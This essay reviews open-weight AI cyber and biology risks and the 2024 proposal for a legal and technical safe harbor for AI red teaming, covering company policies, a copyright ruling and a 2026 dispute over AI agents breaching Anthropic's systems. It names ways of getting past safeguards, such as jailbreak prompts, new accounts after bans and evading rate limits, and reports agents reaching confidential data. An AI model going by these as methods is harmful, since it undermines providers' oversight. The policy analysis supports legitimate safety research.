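A few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. The two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights, and published the results in July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

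### Do the 2024 verdicts still hold?

The low rating for automated vulnerability detection was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it is a poor guide to cyber risk now. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones because nobody is actively defending them.

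Both models are closed, so this isn't evidence about open ones. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would reach the same level between August and November 2026. But AISI warned in July that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat these jumps.

The assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence now looks doubtful. Defenders with access to the leading closed models still get the best tools first, but a head start of a few months does little to help an organisation that takes a year to install a patch.

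Most of this evidence is about what models can do in tests, and there is much less on how often criminals succeed with open models. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that underground markets sell ready-made AI attack tools, but some of those tools may rely on closed models. By the framework's standard, the fourth step is still incomplete for cyberattacks.

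On biology, the co-authors mainly argued that the dangerous information was already on the web and that lab work was the harder part. Lab work is still a barrier, and even the retrained gpt-oss fell short of human experts at finding errors in lab procedures. But the comparison with Wikipedia is no longer very informative. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology, as Wallace and colleagues note. A year later GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The marginal risk compared with web search has probably risen, and repeating the RAND and OpenAI experiments with a current open model would measure the change.

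How much risk open-weight models add compared with closed models depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers given ten attempts get past those safeguards about half the time, which supports the co-authors' warning about trusting closed models. But the developer of a closed model can notice the failed attempts and ban the user, which nobody can do when a model runs on a private computer.

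The case for acting downstream has become stronger, partly because the leading open models are now Chinese. If the US government barred American companies from publishing weights, GLM-5.2 would still be available. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It recommends building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where, among other steps. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 also calls for stronger critical infrastructure and better preparation for new threats, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

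## What would a safe harbor for AI evaluation protect?

Outsiders can only find out how well a closed model's safeguards work by trying to break them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024), which Ramaswami co-wrote, argued that AI companies' own rules discouraged people from trying. It proposed that companies promise a legal safe harbor to protect evaluators from lawsuits and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions.

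### Tests that the rules forbid

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its model, such as generating hate speech. The terms of service make that policy binding, so the company can sue anyone who breaks it or close their account. That applies even to a researcher who asks for hate speech only to test whether the model will write it. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited the kinds of tests that had exposed many known flaws.

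The paper's one detailed example is the image generator Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

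The authors also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. That's understandable, but it means readers can't judge whether the suspensions were unreasonable.

They also describe subtler effects, based on informal discussions with colleagues. Some researchers might choose milder topics to avoid losing their accounts, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many were nervous about testing OpenAI's models, even though the company often enforced its policy loosely. Much of the research instead used Meta's Llama models, which can be downloaded and used without an account.

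Longpre and colleagues call this sample imperfect because it includes only people who had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone the rules had scared off entirely, so it may understate the problem. On the other hand, the people in it wanted easier access for themselves, and nobody counted how often any of this happened.

### Could a company really sue?

Two American laws worry the authors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A company might argue that a customer who tricks its chatbot into ignoring its rules has exceeded their access, though the authors admit the legal analysis is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software.

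Security researchers had already faced legal trouble under the CFAA, and Section 1201 had hampered them enough that they sought and won an exemption. The authors' example from AI is weaker. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. None of the authors' examples involves an AI company suing someone for testing a model, so losing an account was the better-documented danger.

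### What seven companies promised

The authors compared seven companies' policies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking requests | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and some safety research from January 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
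| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

(The paper is inconsistent about Google, since the main text suggests it did offer some protection for security research.)

Security research here means looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. Someone who found a way to read strangers' chats might therefore have had legal protection, but a person who showed that the chatbot gave instructions for self-harm usually had none.

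The last column is not very reassuring. Midjourney had an appeals process, yet Longpre and colleagues cite Southen's case as a suspension with no opportunity to appeal.

### The legal safe harbor

The authors drafted wording that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. The definition of good faith comes from the Department of Justice. The tester must be trying to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make things safer. The authors extended this definition beyond security flaws to cover any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids.

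Four commitments follow:

1. The company will make no DMCA claim against a researcher for getting round its technical protections.
2. It considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws.
3. It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
4. If somebody else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

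The second commitment's wording covers "your security research", although it was meant to protect other kinds of research too. A company that copied the clause word for word could argue that it didn't cover a test for racial bias.

A company also cannot protect researchers from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images on purpose, even for red teaming, so a researcher who tests whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material risks prosecution, and only a government can remove that risk. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The authors wanted governments to give similar assurances for responsible red teaming. They wrote their clauses for US law and left other countries to future work.

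### The technical safe harbor

A researcher with no fear of lawsuits can still lose an account. In the second promise, the company would "make all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts that people use for good-faith research. Specifically, it would:

1. not limit research because the results might be against its interests;
2. run a research access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals;
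3. offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse;
4. reinstate accounts that it turns out to have penalised for good-faith research.

"All reasonable efforts" is weaker than the legal promise's "we will not." The weaker wording is probably unavoidable because automated systems will sometimes suspend the wrong person, so the appeal has to reliably correct those mistakes.

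In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. They would not invade people's privacy, disrupt systems or destroy data. If a flaw exposed somebody else's data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of that data.

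The 90-day wait comes from software security, where it is getting shorter. In November 2026, Anthropic cut the wait for flaws it reports to other organisations to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A short wait makes sense for a bug that a programmer can patch, but flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to correct and may need a different deadline.

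### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues say that removing this discretion is the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Their case is strong because a researcher most needs protection after finding something that embarrasses the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to find fault with the researcher.

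Under the proposal, a court would decide whether a researcher qualified for the legal safe harbor, and ideally an independent reviewer would hear appeals over accounts. But proving good faith in court is expensive, and a student without a lawyer may prefer to drop the project.

The paper's appendix sketches how the account process might work. Suppose Lena, a doctoral student, wants to test whether a chatbot gives more dangerous answers about self-harm in Zulu than in English. Before she starts, she fills in a form with her name, proof of her university affiliation, her collaborators, the dates of her study and the key that identifies her account. She also lists the forbidden topics she plans to raise.

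In her second week, the company's monitoring system flags her account. The company could simply suspend her if she hadn't filled in a form, but because she has, an employee checks whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether her requests fit her stated topic and dates, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without warning the company. She passes these checks and continues her work.

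A month later she starts asking about overdoses of common medicines. Lena thinks these questions are part of her topic, but the company disagrees, suspends her account and tells her supervisor why. She appeals. An impartial reviewer reads her form, hears from the university that it supports the project, and decides within 30 days that overdoses are a form of self-harm. The company restores her account. Lena reports her findings through the same system and publishes them 90 days later.

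Southen might not have got as far as Lena, who lost a month of work. He was an artist, and the paper lists no institution for him, so he could have failed the employee's first check. The sketch might therefore not protect the person whose case the paper uses to show why protection is needed. Some non-profits would count as well as universities, and one of those could perhaps sponsor an outsider. The legal safe harbor doesn't have this gap, because it covers anyone who follows the rules.

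Companies could also leave the vetting to universities and non-profits, which would approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they gave out. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A company might choose only friendly partners, so the authors suggested that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, should help with the choice.

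### Would it help attackers?

An attacker could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules never qualifies, so the company can still sue them. This argument comes from Abdo and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbor for people who study social media in 2022.

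This reply is convincing about lawsuits but less so about accounts. If a company leaves an impostor's account open while it checks a form, the impostor may get useful answers that no later ruling can take back. Pre-registration reduces this risk by giving the company a name and an institution to contact. The draft also restricts penalties without requiring the company to turn off the model's filters, so an impostor would get more attempts at a guarded model, which would still be of some use to them.

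Doing nothing also has a downside, because honest researchers are reluctant to look for weaknesses when they could lose their accounts and careers, while criminals look for them whatever the terms of service say.

By the paper's own account, its proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and better evidence on the trade-offs. That evidence matters more now because a few extra days with a chatbot from early 2024 were of little use to a hacker, but the same time with one of the strongest models of 2026 could be very useful. Companies have good reason to vet people more strictly before granting them exemptions for those newer models.

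### The open letter and the companies' response

Ramaswami and seven co-authors released an open letter alongside the paper. In a post announcing it, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues listed suspensions and limits on how fast a user can send requests among the obstacles to research.

DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests, that a legal safe harbor "indemnify" good-faith research and that independent reviewers assess researchers' applications for access. Indemnifying someone usually means covering their losses, which none of the draft clauses would do. If a third party sued a researcher, the researcher would get a statement of support from the company but no help with the legal bill.

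Over 350 researchers and advocates signed, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors. Ramaswami is not one of the six.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper before the letter came out. In January 2024, it widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is the clearest effect the proposal had on a company. The authors thought the scope was still ambiguous, and the word "academic" could exclude a journalist or an artist.

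Cohere already allowed people to attack its models, provided they reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the result, but it had made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta still reserved sole discretion when the letter came out, and the authors' comparison listed no safe harbor for Google, Inflection or Midjourney.

In February 2025 a Stanford HAI brief reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That finding draws on the paper's review of seven companies, so it is better evidence about early 2024 than about the following year. Companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but had kept that pledge unevenly. The brief urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority, whereas the paper had mainly asked companies to act voluntarily.

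### The copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from Section 1201 on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. A 2023 petition sought an exemption for research on AI bias, and the request grew to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally, including tests for sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

The decision came that October (Federal Register, 2024). Opponents had argued that the exemption was premature and so broad that it might cover Blu-ray players. NTIA supported an exemption. It thought Section 1201 didn't apply to most of the research, but it believed academics who said the law was discouraging them from doing it. The Copyright Office recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which a copyright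 exemption would not change.

Still, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office considered three common techniques to fall outside Section 1201: using prompts that get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on the rate of requests. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under Section 1201 for any of these now has a good answer. Other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal.

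The ruling makes the first clause of the legal safe harbor less important than it seemed in March 2024. The second clause matters as much as ever because the ruling does not affect the CFAA. The ruling also strengthens the argument for the technical safe harbor, because the Copyright Office, like the authors, attributed the problem to the company's power over accounts.

Legal protection for reporting a flaw can be uncertain too. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a 2015 law broadly protects organisations from liability for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but that protection may not cover reports that a model discriminates or produces fake intimate images. The Department of Justice said in 2024 that it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. The next round of copyright exemptions is due in 2027.

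### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed that people can disagree about the rules even when a company has invited the testing. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral did this under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

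This was traditional security research, and Cathedral did not get in through Claude, so it is poor evidence about how companies treat people who test a model's behaviour. But the draft safe harbor uses the same kind of rules for both kinds of testing.

Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of systems and that it had cut off Cathedral's access the same day, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the bug-bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had limited its data access to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, now Ramaswami's colleague at Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for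 the *Post* and said Cathedral had found significant problems.

Under the rules Ramaswami and his co-authors proposed, a researcher who reaches confidential data must stop and report it, so much would depend on what Cathedral did when its agents first reached such data. The published accounts don't establish what it did, but an independent reviewer with access to both sides' logs might be able to.

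The route in creates another problem, because Anthropic can authorise tests of its own systems but can't waive another company's right to sue over that company's software. If one of the vendors sued, the draft safe harbor would require Anthropic to support Cathedral only if Cathedral had followed the rules, and Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether it did.
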